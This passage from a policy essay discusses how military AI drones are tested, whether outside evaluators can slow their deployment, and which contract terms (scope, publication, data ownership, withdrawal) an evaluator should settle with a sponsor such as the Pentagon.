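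American companies have already benefited from testing in combat. Steckler says expensive American drones struggled early in the war and Ukrainian fighters criticised them. Some companies then developed their products at the front, including several backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Their drones have now flown thousands of missions, giving the companies more practice against Russian jamming than any range in Alaska or the Mojave could have.

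### Do fewer tests mean fewer weapons?

In a war for survival, running fewer controlled tests would probably reduce knowledge but barely reduce deployment. Ukraine needs drones regardless of test results. Steckler likewise expects that a war with China would remove most of the obstacles that now slow military AI in the United States, although it would not solve every technical or industrial problem.

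In peacetime, the effect of declining to take part in a test depends on whether a missing test can stop the purchase. It can for a major American programme, but often can't for a cheap drone on a fast track. An outsider who wants to slow down such a drone will usually achieve more by campaigning for a rule that requires the test than by declining to take part in it.

Declining to take part can still work if very few people have the necessary skill. The drone-swarm contest suggests that too many AI companies have it. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal had been among the winners. The Pentagon had also turned down Anthropic, but it still had xAI and the two teams with OpenAI. A refusal by all the leading companies would have mattered much more,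 but each has a reason to take a contract the others refuse.

Poor testing might also reduce deployment by making soldiers distrust the weapons, as Kane and Chaudhry argued. Steckler likewise thinks that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. If so, the cuts to the test office may have slowed the deployment of some weapons they were meant to speed up. Little direct evidence supports this, and soldiers in Ukraine seem to have gained confidence in drones by using them.

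Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise the more alarming possibility that leaders who don't know what their AI weapons can do might look for a conflict in which to try them. The researchers give no example of a government that has started a conflict for this reason. But a government already considering a small intervention might see the chance to test its drones as another reason to go ahead, and good test ranges would weaken that reason.

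### Terms to settle before joining

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it signs, while the sponsor still wants the evaluator's name on the project. Before then, it should settle what its work covers, what it may publish, who keeps the data, and how it can leave.

OpenAI's part in the drone-swarm contest is an example of limited scope. Its technology would only translate spoken commands into instructions for the drones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. But the contest has five phases, which begin with software and end with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". Once other companies have added weapons and targeting, the translation software will be passing on orders to attack. An evaluator should therefore agree to one phase at a time, under a contract that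 names the software version, the question to be tested and the decision the sponsor may use the answer for. The sponsor may still quote the answer in support of something else, so the evaluator also needs the right to correct the sponsor publicly.

That right is of little use if the evaluator can't publish. It could ask to release its methods and the types of failure it finds after a security review of at most 30 days, with an outsider settling disputes over what to remove. This can quickly fail if the sponsor classifies the project, because publishing classified information is a crime even if the contract permits it. The evaluator can protect itself by using only unclassified material, such as an unarmed stand-in and invented scenes, though the results will be less realistic. If it needs secret data, it can ask for permission to tell the congressional defence committees what it found.

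The evaluator should also keep ownership of its scenes, labels and simulator, and the contract should forbid the company from training on them. Governments often claim rights in data they have paid for, so an evaluator that wants to own its scenes may have to build them with other money, such as a foundation grant. The training ban is also hard to enforce. The evaluator can put an odd detail in a few scenes, such as an ambulance with a blue roof, and check whether the system's next version handles those scenes suspiciously well. This may catch careless copying, but not engineers who build similar scenes from memory.

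The right to withdraw is the hardest to protect. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safety promises if the Pentagon can label it a security risk over any safeguard it dislikes. The appeals court's majority was worried more narrowly that a supplier might disable a system the military depends on. An outside evaluator can avoid that concern by having no control over the software soldiers use, so that its withdrawal doesn't disable anything. But an AI company that also sells to the Pentagon can still lose its other contracts if it withdraws, which makes it a poor choice for work that may require withdrawing.

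An evaluator that leaves quietly also warns nobody. Google left the contest in February, and Bloomberg did not report the ethics review until the end of April. The contract should let the evaluator announce that it has left and give at least a general reason, such as "the sponsor would not accept our failure criteria". A sponsor will resist this, because the announcement could do more damage than a bad test result. The evaluator's first chance to leave should come before it delivers a simulator or trains the army's staff to use it, because after that the work can continue without the evaluator.
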